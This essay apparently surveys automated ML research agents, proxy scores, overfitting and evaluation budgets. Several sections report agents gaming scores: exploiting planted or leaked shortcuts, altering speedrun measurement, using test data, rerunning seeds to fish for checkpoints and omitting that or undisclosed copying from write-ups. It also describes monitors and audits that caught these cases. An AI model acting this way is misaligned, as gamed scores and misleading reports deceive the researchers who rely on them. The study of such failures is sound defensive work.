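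Agents have nevertheless shown a large gap between validation and test results on MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in Meta's earlier agent, AIRA-dojo. In 2025 experiments, choosing that agent's final answer by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. An agent couldn't do this in a real contest, but the gain shows that AIRA-dojo had often found a better answer than the one it submitted.

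Performance also peaked early and then declined in longer searches. Earlier work attributed this to overfitting, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected unreliable evaluation. The older agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, so a candidate could win through an easy split or a bug in its evaluation code. For AIRA2, the team fixed the splits once, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final answer. A separate program scored the candidates, and the agents never saw the labels in the two 10% portions.

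The table shows the average percentile on the human leaderboards, with all other parts of the system unchanged.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Chosen and reported by the agent | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With fixed evaluation, the decline disappeared. Choosing the final answer on the data used during the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%. The untouched data should have worked clearly better if the agents had been fitting the search data closely, so this is good evidence that most of the earlier decline was not due to overfitting. The comparison changed the splits, the access to labels and the scoring program together, so it is less clear which change mattered most. The submitted answers were still about four percentile points below the best ones by test score, and the team warns that true overfitting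 may appear as agents get more compute.

Newer agents also keep improving on hidden data. *AutoResearchExam* (Bespoke Labs, 2026) gives agents 24 hours on each of 29 research tasks, with unlimited submissions and a validation score after each one. On average, the hidden test scores of their best submissions rose throughout the day. Models that submitted more often did not do better on the test (correlation -0.26), though the comparison covers too few models to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap between validation and test scores does not prove overfitting, because the hidden test may be harder.

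### Agents that seek the score

Architecture search offers little guidance on deliberate gaming, because an architecture can benefit from a faulty score only by accident.

In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues tried to remove exploitable patterns from their data and withheld the labels from the agents. The agents still found several kinds of shortcut, none of which the researchers had predicted. Some exploited patterns in the data, some relied on lucky seeds, and others extracted information that the scoring system was not supposed to reveal. When the team patched the environment, the agents found new shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same shortcuts.

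In its later study of ten alignment failures, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 agent transcripts. Claude found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Even this low rate matters because selection favours successful exploits. With an average of about 160 transcripts per failure, each search would include about four attempts to cheat.

Real and false gains can mix, as they did in the CIFAR speedrun, a public challenge to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible on one GPU. In a 2026 test, Claude Fable 5 appeared to improve on the record-holding code by 22%. After the testers removed changes that affected only the measurement, its best solution was 7.6% faster, at 1.83 seconds instead of 1.98, which was still a new record and came from a real idea. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also tried to influence the measurement, but neither beat the previous record. Fable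 often made such changes after it had finished its legitimate work and the system prompted it to keep improving.

Agents game the score much more often when a shortcut is easy to find. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks with a shortcut planted in the data. Using the shortcut raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one. In one task, the same data sources appeared in both the training and public test sets, so an agent could look up a source's past values instead of learning to predict them. Language-model judges found that the agents exploited a shortcut in 57.1% of runs.

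Some of these runs are hard to call cheating, because in half of all runs the instructions were only to optimise the public score. In the other half, the instructions also warned against such shortcuts, but the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference, and four of the seven models showed no significant change. Better instructions alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because transcripts from six of the seven models usually showed that the model had already recognised it.

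Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in every task and got their 57.1% by counting any final solution that relied on it. Anthropic got its 2.4% by counting attempts to cheat in a working research project. The two figures therefore measure different things, and neither is a general rate of cheating by research agents.

### Three sources of false gains

Unintentional overfitting, exploitation of patterns in a dataset and deliberate gaming can all produce the same rise in the score, but each needs a different remedy.

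| Source of the gain | Check that can miss it | More useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest overfitting: luck in the seeds or validation examples | Repeating only the seeds, or only the examples | New seeds and fresh examples, a larger validation set, less detailed scores |
| Dataset patterns: regularities that predict the answer without the intended skill | New seeds, or fresh examples from the same source | Entirely new datasets, or splits that keep related examples together |
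| Deliberate gaming: actions that raise the score by means the designers did not intend | Repeating the same faulty measurement | Scoring outside the agent's control, monitoring, an independent audit |

Wen and colleagues held back harder mathematics and coding problems to test whether the agents' methods generalised, but methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed because the harder problems contained the same patterns. The team therefore recommends searching with several datasets and testing the resulting methods on entirely new ones.

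Bertran and colleagues' short summaries work better for detecting overfitting to the validation data. In a separate experiment, they gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. A fresh agent with a 128-token summary failed to reproduce the validation result in all 38 cases, but it also failed in six of the other 64, which were false alarms. The check could miss a pattern also present in the training data, since the fresh agent could exploit it too.

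An agent that tries many seeds and reports the best result may be selecting for luck on purpose or without realising it. The score doesn't show which, but the agent's transcript might. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts tend to appear in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not hold for future models.

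## How to detect divergence and spend an evaluation budget

Checking a research agent uses compute that could have run more experiments. The normal model from earlier sections shows how to divide a fixed budget between low-compute runs and full ones, and how that division changes when the score is biased.

### Dividing 1,000 units

Suppose a team has 1,000 units of compute. A proxy run uses 1 unit, a full run uses 100, and the correlation between their scores is 0.7. Assume for now that a full run measures the target exactly. If the team spends everything on full runs, it can test ten candidates, and the best will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If it spends everything on proxy runs, the top scorer of 1,000 will average 0.7 × 3.24 = 2.27 standard deviations above the mean on the target.

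A mixed plan does better. The team gives 500 candidates a cheap run, gives the best five a full run, and keeps the winner. The five finalists' cheap scores average 2.62 standard deviations above the mean. Their target values vary with a standard deviation of about 0.75, and the best of five normal draws is 1.16 standard deviations above average. The expected winner is therefore at

$$0.7 \times 2.62 + 1.16 \times 0.75 \approx 2.7$$

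Halving the number of proxy runs does little harm, because the best proxy score averages 3.04 with 500 runs and 3.24 with 1,000. The 500 units saved are enough for five full runs, which correct much of the proxy score's error.

The exact split hardly matters at this correlation, since four, five or six full runs all give about 2.7. The table shows how the best split depends on the proxy.

| Correlation | Ten full runs only | 1,000 cheap runs only | Best number of full runs, rest cheap | Winner with that split |
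|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 7 or 8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3 | 3.0 |

A mixed plan beats both pure plans even when the proxy is poor. If the team is unsure of the correlation, it is usually safer to do too many full runs than too few. Choosing seven full runs loses only 0.05 if the correlation is 0.7, while choosing three loses about 0.3 if the correlation is 0.3. Adding more stages, as in successive halving, can make better use of the budget when intermediate-length runs are informative.

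### Adding a systematic bias

The results above hold for normally distributed bias as well as noise, because each candidate gets only one proxy run. Repeated runs reduce only the noise. If the team uses no full runs and gives 1,000 candidates one proxy run each, the winner averages 2.3. If it instead gives 250 candidates four proxy runs each, the winner averages 2.5 when the error is all noise but only 2.0 when it is all bias.

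A rare bias can do much more damage. Suppose 2% of candidates share a feature that raises their proxy score by four standard deviations but has no effect on the target.

| Plan | Without the biased feature | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random full runs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 cheap runs | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 500 cheap runs, then five full runs | 2.7 | 1.5 |

In the mixed plan, about ten of the 500 candidates have the feature, and almost all the finalists are among them. The full runs measure these finalists correctly, but the better candidates never reach that stage. The overall correlation falls only from 0.70 to 0.61, so a check on random candidates could easily miss the problem.

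A team can check the shortlist before starting the full runs. If all five finalists use the same trick, it can give two of the places to the best candidates without that trick, which brings the expected winner back to at least 2.4. It can also reserve one of the five places for a candidate chosen at random. When there is no such bias, this lowers the expected winner by only about 0.05. The team learns little from one random candidate, but over many searches these runs give it a sample chosen without the proxy.

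### Tests and their costs

| Test | Cost | Error it catches | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with size, random choice and tuning alone | Almost nothing for size, up to another full search for each of the others | Gains that need no new idea | A baseline that nobody tuned properly |
| Fully evaluate a sample, including top scorers | A few full runs for a rough check, 50 or more for a correlation | A cheap score that misranks candidates | Errors in the full evaluation |
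| Repeat with new seeds | About 4 to 13 runs of each version | Lucky runs | Anything that recurs in every run |
| Re-test accepted changes after a change of scale or data | About one run per accepted change | Settings that no longer help | Good ideas that the search rejected |
| Keep a test that the loop never queries | One evaluation, plus data withheld from training | Overfitting to the search score | Flaws that both tests share |

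**Simple baselines.** The easiest check is whether the winner is just larger than its rivals or was trained for longer. Tuning is a harder baseline to beat. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) gave an autoresearch agent and a classical optimiser 50 trials each on four datasets, and the optimiser matched or beat the agent on three. When a language model proposed new components and an optimiser tuned them, the results improved on all four. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, classical optimisers reached a similar score about four times faster than an agent that used a mid-sized open-weight model to edit the code. A gain that tuning can match is still a gain, but it isn't evidence that the agent found a better method.

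**A sample of full evaluations** gives an estimate of the correlation $r$ between proxy scores and full-evaluation results, with a standard error of roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ candidates. If $r = 0.7$, the standard error is 0.17 with ten candidates and 0.07 with 50. Fifty full runs would take 5,000 units, five times the budget in the example, so this check makes sense only if many searches will use the same proxy.

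Measuring the correlation among the best candidates takes even more runs. In the top tenth by cheap score, the normal model predicts a correlation of 0.37 for a healthy proxy. A team would need about 55 full runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from zero. A rougher test is to fully evaluate three random candidates and compare their average with the finalists'. In the example, the finalists should be ahead by 1.8 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.7. With the rare bias, the lead would shrink to about 0.5.

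An agent that edits one program needs a slightly different measure, because each decision compares a new version with the current one. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) defines two that suit this case. If $\Delta_V$ is the change in the proxy and $\Delta_*$ is the real change, they are

$$\text{sign agreement} = \Pr(\operatorname{sgn}\Delta_V = \operatorname{sgn}\Delta_*), \qquad \text{reversal rate} = \Pr(\Delta_* < 0 \mid \Delta_V > 0)$$

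leaving ties out of the sign agreement. The paper measures both on the changes that the search actually proposes. This matters because the reversal rate depends on how good the proposals are. With normally distributed changes and a correlation of 0.7, a quarter of apparent gains are real losses if half of all proposals help. If only 16% help, the same proxy has a reversal rate of about 56%.

**New seeds.** If a real improvement is $\delta$ times the standard deviation of the run-to-run noise, the number of runs needed for each version is about

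$$k \approx \frac{12.4}{\delta^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of accepting a useless change. An improvement as large as the noise therefore takes 13 runs of each version, and one twice as large takes four. A team can't afford this for every experiment, but it can for the few changes that matter most.

Whole searches also vary. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, three runs of the classical optimiser CMA-ES ended between 0.9741 and 0.9829, a range as wide as the gap between its average and that of random search. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents on 108 tasks and found that 18% to 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, changed score band over five runs. Agents may not propose repeat runs themselves. Safdar and Saadeldin listed experiments with several seeds in their agent's instructions, but it never proposed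 one in about 100 experiments.

When a team moves to a larger model or new data, it can train the complete new version, then retrain it with the accepted changes removed one at a time. With 20 changes, this takes 21 runs, not counting repeats. Removing changes in groups takes fewer runs, but a helpful change can hide a harmful one in the same group. Neither method recovers ideas that were rejected at the smaller scale, so the team should also retry a few of those, especially ones whose models learned slowly but were still improving when the run ended.

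The final test should use data and scoring code that the agent can't see or change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends freezing each candidate before drawing the audit sample, so that nobody can adjust the candidate to fit the sample. The agent's own report can't replace this test. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent claimed in every one of a task's 54 cycles that its change would help, but an independent measurement found no improvement in 56% of them.

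In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the original code and data for 12 scientific prediction tasks, and it gamed the evaluation in five. For example, it used test data to choose models or reported results on a favourable subset. The researchers then fixed the data splits, hid the test data and had a separate agent run the final test while another audited the transcripts. In the main study of 25 tasks, the auditors found no gaming. This result is more convincing because auditors built on three different model families had caught every known case from the pilot.

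The protection took a lot of human work because the team had to reproduce each published result and repair some of the original code. The two studies also used different tasks, so the new procedure may not account for the whole difference. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes running the audit during the search instead, so that the team can repair the evaluator before the agent builds on a false gain.

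### Staged selection for Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used staged evaluation in a search for new optimisers at Google. The search started from AdamW and changed its code at random, keeping the versions that scored best. Each proxy test trained a small model in under 20 minutes on one chip, but the optimisers were intended for tasks that could be more than 10,000 times larger. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days.

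The team first checked whether the search was worth running by comparing it with tuning AdamW's constants and with trying random programs, each given four times as much compute as the search. The evolutionary search clearly beat both. In a separate test of more than two million random programs, the best was much worse than AdamW, so good programs were very rare in this search space.

Next, the team tested programs from the search on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy task. The proxy score kept rising, but performance on the larger task eventually fell, a pattern the paper calls meta-overfitting. Without the larger task, the team would have missed this divergence. The decline began after about 15% of the search in one run and about 90% in another. Across 50 runs, those in which it began later tended to find programs that generalised better.

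The team chose a program through a series of increasingly large tests. Only programs that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the proxy task were tested on one 100 times larger. The team also removed code that had little effect, expecting simpler programs to generalise better. The result was Lion, which keeps a running average of past gradients and uses only the sign of each update. It raised the accuracy of some image models by up to two percentage points and saved up to half the compute in some language-model tests. As with successive halving, an early test can still eliminate a program that would have won only at the largest scale.

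### The ladder of sizes in Genesys

Genesys, a system of language-model agents that designs new language-model architectures, spreads its evaluations over several model sizes. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, planned 1,000 training runs at 14 million parameters and progressively fewer at larger sizes, down to five at 350 million. If $\beta_i$ is the number of runs at size $i$, the rule is

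$$\beta_{i+1} \approx s_i\,\beta_i, \qquad s_i < 1$$

where $s_i$ is the share of runs that continue to the next size. The system releases the larger runs gradually. If $s_i$ is a quarter, about four runs at one size open up one at the next, so early designs can't use up the whole budget for large runs.

Most of the compute still goes to the largest models. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the small models train on 0.7 billion tokens while the largest train on 50 billion. One of the largest runs therefore takes as much compute as about 1,800 small ones, and the five largest together take about nine times as much as all 1,000 small runs.

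Using experimental results improved the search. After 500 designs, average performance had risen by 5.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 when the system selected designs without seeing any results. The ladder found architectures competitive with human designs, but the results do not show that it found better ones. On nine tests at 350 million parameters, the best new architecture averaged 61.81% and a standard GPT model 61.78%. The five selected designs averaged 60.2%, while five human designs averaged 60.8%. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that their designs won six of the nine tests, but different designs won different tests, and picking the best of five on each test makes wins by chance more likely.

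### Proxies that change during the search

ArchPilot, the system from Yuan and colleagues that adjusts its proxies to match full runs, uses the same short training run to calculate three scores. It measures validation loss on normal data, on data with added noise, and on data with some input features hidden. The combined score is

$$s(c) = \sum_i \lambda_i d_i x_i(c), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1, \quad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

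where $x_i(c)$ is proxy $i$'s score for candidate $c$, $\lambda_i$ is its weight and $d_i$ is +1 or -1, so that higher is always better. To update the weights, the system finds those that best predict the full results $Y$ from the matrix of proxy scores $Z$:

$$\hat\lambda = \arg\min_\lambda \; \|Z\lambda - Y\|^2 + \alpha\|\lambda\|^2$$

The second term discourages extreme weights, and the system then adjusts the weights to be non-negative and add up to one. After a large change in the weights, it rescores the old candidates and restarts the search from the best of those with full results. This avoids comparing scores computed with different weights. When time is short or too many candidates crash, the system stops using proxies and does only full runs.

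On the 75 tasks of MLE-bench, with 2.5 GPU-hours per task, ArchPilot won medals on 14 and the best earlier agent on 13. ArchPilot's average leaderboard position was also better, particularly on difficult tasks. The comparison was between complete agents, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the proxies. All three proxy scores come from the same short run, so they are all likely to be too low for a good candidate that learns slowly, and reweighting them can't correct this.

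Baskaran and colleagues (ICML 2026) use their external proxy inside MLEvolve, an agent that Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed to share ideas between separate lines of search. MLEvolve increasingly starts from the best-scoring solutions anywhere in the search, so a candidate that scored well because its test was unusually easy could mislead every later step. Giving every candidate the same test prevents this.

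The record result, an average error of 0.1354, came from a 12-hour run on predicting pressure in medical ventilators. Measuring how much the external proxy contributed would require a matching run without it. The tests also become more thorough as the search narrows, so old and new scores are comparable only if the system re-evaluates the earlier top candidates.

### Repairing a proxy with rationed results

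When official results are scarce, each one can also help to improve the proxy. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents in a contest to predict how unfamiliar human cell lines respond when a gene is suppressed. The contest allowed two official scores a day. Over 34 days, the agents ran 4,550 experiments on local proxies and made 47 official submissions.

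| Local proxy | Correlation with official score |
|---|---|
| Two cell lines similar to the training data | 0.24 |
| A stem cell line unlike the training data | 0.79 |
| The same line, adjusted to the contest's measurement depth | 0.88 |
| Nine cell lines, each treated as new in turn | 0.76 |

The agents made the adjustment in the third row after a submission gained 0.0115 on the official score but lost 0.010 on the proxy. They found that the stem cell data was much less noisy than the contest data because it had about 54,000 counted molecules per cell, compared with a median of 20,000. They randomly discarded counts from the stem cell data until its counts per cell matched those in the contest data.

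A researcher found another fault by noticing that one of the six parts of the official score had been zero for every submission. That part is zero for any error above a threshold, so reducing the error did not raise the score unless the error fell to the threshold. After the team made the underlying error a separate objective, the agents achieved the largest gain of the campaign. Checking whether each part of a score varies between candidates takes almost no effort.

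The correlations overstate how useful the later proxies were for individual decisions. Official scores rose during the month, so a proxy could correlate well with them by following the general trend. The last proxy got the direction of a change right in seven of ten cases, and random guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.

The contest also provided an independent check by scoring each team's final entry once on three new cell lines. The agents' score fell by 0.014, from 0.234 to 0.220. Other teams with similar scores had a median drop of 0.012, so a month of optimizing against the proxy had not caused unusual overfitting.

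### A bias in both evaluations

All the budget calculations assumed that a full run measures the target exactly. Suppose instead that its score has a correlation of 0.8 with what the team wants, and that the cheap run shares the same bias. The expected true quality of the winners then falls by a fifth, from 1.5, 2.3 and 2.7 to 1.2, 1.8 and 2.2. The correlation between cheap and full runs is still 0.7, and the apparent gains still hold up on new seeds, so neither check reveals the shortfall. More compute will find candidates with higher full scores, but their true gains will still be a fifth smaller than the measured ones.

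A weak baseline, such as a badly tuned AdamW, can cause this kind of error because a new optimiser can then beat it in both the proxy test and the full one. Giving both optimisers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared value would handicap at least one.

After careful tuning, they found that optimisers of Lion's general type were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW on language models. Chen and colleagues had reported savings of up to half the compute, or a twofold speed-up. Chen's team say they tuned every optimiser for each task, so a weak baseline may not explain the difference, and they also found no significant advantage on some large language datasets. If the baseline or data in either team's experiment favoured one optimiser, repeating that experiment would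 not resolve the disagreement. Resolving it would require a comparison with independently tuned baselines and different data.

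## Research with no full-cost evaluation

Architecture-search researchers could always take the architecture that a supernet or a zero-cost metric had chosen, train it from scratch, and measure how good it was. They could also train a sample of the other candidates and count how often the proxy had been wrong. Nearly all the measurements in the earlier sections come from this full training.

Much research has no full-cost evaluation. A researcher can't run a quick experiment to find out whether an unfinished theory is worth another year of work. Developers can't give a powerful AI system the opportunity to cause serious harm to see whether it would. In other cases, researchers learn the answer only after others have built on the result or a company has released the model.

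### The argument in four premises

1. Selecting on an imperfect score favours candidates that the score overrates.
2. Proxies alone can't reveal an error that they all share.
3. For some questions, nobody can measure the target before acting on the answer.
4. Nothing that happens afterwards exposes the mistake in time.

If all four are true, an automated search can produce convincing but wrong results, and searching harder can make them more convincing without making them more accurate.

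The first premise is the optimizer's curse. The second follows from the earlier model $P = T + B + N$. When two evaluators share a bias that is unrelated to the target, the correlation $\rho$ between their scores depends on the target and the bias only through the sum of their variances. No quantity of proxy scores can separate the two, so $\rho$ reveals only that

$$0 \le \text{corr}(P,T) \le \sqrt{\rho}$$

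For Zhang and colleagues' closely matching supernets, this means the correlation with true accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 0.991. They could calculate the actual correlation, 0.618, only because the NAS-Bench-101 team had trained every network.

Whether the last two premises hold depends on the field. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues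 point out that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology.

The fourth premise probably doesn't hold for most machine-learning research, because somebody eventually trains the large model and a useless optimiser does worse than the alternatives. The damage is then mainly wasted time, but a lot of time can be wasted if the error is found late. If each accepted finding has a 10% chance of a hidden error and each new finding depends on all the earlier ones, the chance that the first ten are all sound is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%.

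### The original authors as judges

One substitute for a full-cost evaluation is to ask people who have already worked on the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new tabular data no longer resembles the data a model can handle.

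In what the team calls a shadow evaluation, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of one paper and had six days, $3,000 of language-model use and separate GPU credits to answer it. The agent could use the internet, but the answer wasn't online. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections.

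The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken GPU environments and started from hypotheses that resembled the original authors' early ideas. But they dropped these hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on data shifts had rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and eventually argued that no such detector could exist. One of the authors called that inference "a huge leap". A small test, like a short training run, can eliminate an idea that needed a larger or better-designed test.

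The agents could also consult language-model reviewers. In about 15 rounds, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. This record doesn't validate the automated reviewer, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

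Two papers are a small sample. If agents could succeed on 60% of such projects, they would still fail at both 16% of the time, though the very low scores are stronger evidence than that calculation reflects. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures but did not add a new question to the sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

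Blind peer review would remove some of these biases, but it is also a noisy proxy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

*Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, in which agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Ten scientists helped define what a good follow-up would require, and a language model grades the follow-ups. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents made 135 submissions. Only 21 passed the first stage, which includes checking that reported numbers match recorded results. None passed all three stages, partly because missing one criterion fails a whole stage. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded everything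 four times, which reduces noise but not any bias.

### Rediscovering a human method

InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, uses a different reference point, the gain from a method that people had invented but the agents had never seen. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Standard reinforcement learning on code or mathematics gives a language model one number per attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, which makes the training signal much more detailed.

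In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to develop a new training method that would beat a strong baseline. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. At equal training time, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and that seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

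The agents' own write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets luck raise the best score. The transcripts show that both recognised the problem and went ahead, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye could correct the record because they checked the runs, but where nobody can do that, readers may have only the write-up.

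Newer models appeared before Epoch finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by building on a partial copy of SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so implementing a known idea was still difficult for them. Their results can't measure innovation, however, because this kind of test only works if the answer isn't in the models' training data.

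SDPO is also a demanding standard, because published methods are selected from many human attempts. Comparing it with a single project by each agent probably exaggerates the gap between agents and a typical researcher.

### Strong results on a scored task

Agents of the same generation did much better on a task with a fast, carefully checked score. For Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company ran 18 models 153 times on an optimiser speedrun. The task is to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed validation loss in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps and had no internet access. The human record was 2,600 steps, and Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closes

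$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} \approx 82\%$$

of the gap. Lucky seeds can't explain this, because a new record had to hold on average over eight runs with seeds that the agent couldn't change. The margin left about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck.

Almost all the models found similar ideas but differed in how they ran experiments. Weaker models abandoned a whole family of ideas after a bad result on one seed or mistook their own bugs for evidence against it. The best ones repeated tests with borderline results, retried failed ideas when the recipe changed and removed parts that had stopped helping. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run. The speedrun therefore provides good evidence of experimental skill but little evidence about whether agents can open a new line of research.

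Two models took part in both tests.

| Model | Speedrun: share of the gap to the human record | InnovationEval: share of SDPO's gain at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 82% | No improvement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 15% |

The model that was far ahead on one test was behind on the other. With two models and one InnovationEval task, this could be chance. The speedrun results are also the best of several attempts, and two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, or about eight percentage points of the gap. Kirgis and colleagues mention another possible reason, that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If so, the limits did not prevent its speedrun result.

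Agents on InnovationEval could also measure their progress, so the lack of a score can't explain their poor results. Fable 5 didn't have less compute either, since its 8.7 days on eight GPUs come to at most about 1,700 GPU-hours. The main differences were probably that InnovationEval asked agents for something new and started from a stronger baseline relative to what they knew.

### Benchmarks of research ability as proxies

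A benchmark of AI research is itself a proxy for research ability. When Wijk, Lin and colleagues introduced *RE-Bench*, an early example, few tests compared agents directly with human experts. Many now do, but most measure progress on a fixed score, so they don't test how well an agent chooses a question or decides when an approach has failed.

Some benchmark results are also very uncertain. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete at 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, after discarding attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider this a robust measurement, and concluded from other evidence that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

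OpenAI's evidence on the same model is mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol scored 16.2 points above its predecessor on an internal benchmark of self-improvement and ran the post-training of a smaller model from a brief prompt. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement.

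Progress on scored tasks is nevertheless real and fast. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. The ideas have also improved. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 achieved most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, while Fable 5 also introduced new ideas.

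Newer models may do better at open-ended research than the ones in the shadow evaluations, but high benchmark scores don't establish this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### What follows for forecasts

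Forecasts of rapid self-improvement assume that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. The effect depends on how much of that research it can accelerate. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of the work accelerated 100-fold | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
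| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 99% | 50 |

Scored tasks are mainly evidence about $s$, while tests of whole projects are evidence about $p$. An agent that closes 82% of the gap on a speedrun has not automated 82% of a researcher's job. Two rejected papers don't show that the automated share is zero either, since the agents in the shadow evaluations did all the engineering.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect quick progress where success is easy to verify, such as making existing systems more efficient. They doubt that this will lead to explosive progress, because other factors, including open-ended research, computing power and real-world data, would limit it. But in their paper with Kirgis, they concede that AI progress may not depend on the open-ended skills they tested. If most advances come from improving well-chosen scores, $p$ could already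 be large. Nobody has measured how much frontier research works this way, so forecasters have to assume a figure.

The formula also treats $p$ as fixed, but better training or tools could remove the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found, and the share would then rise quickly. They plan to repeat shadow evaluations with new papers and new models, which would show whether that is happening.

### Alignment failures that benchmarks can measure

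*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the Anthropic study of ten alignment failures and argues for automating alignment research whose results can be scored. It argues that public benchmarks already measure failures such as deception, and that researchers' time is the bottleneck because each fix requires a slow cycle of proposals, experiments and checks. It also describes such work as comparatively safe to automate, since each fix is judged on benchmarks chosen in advance.

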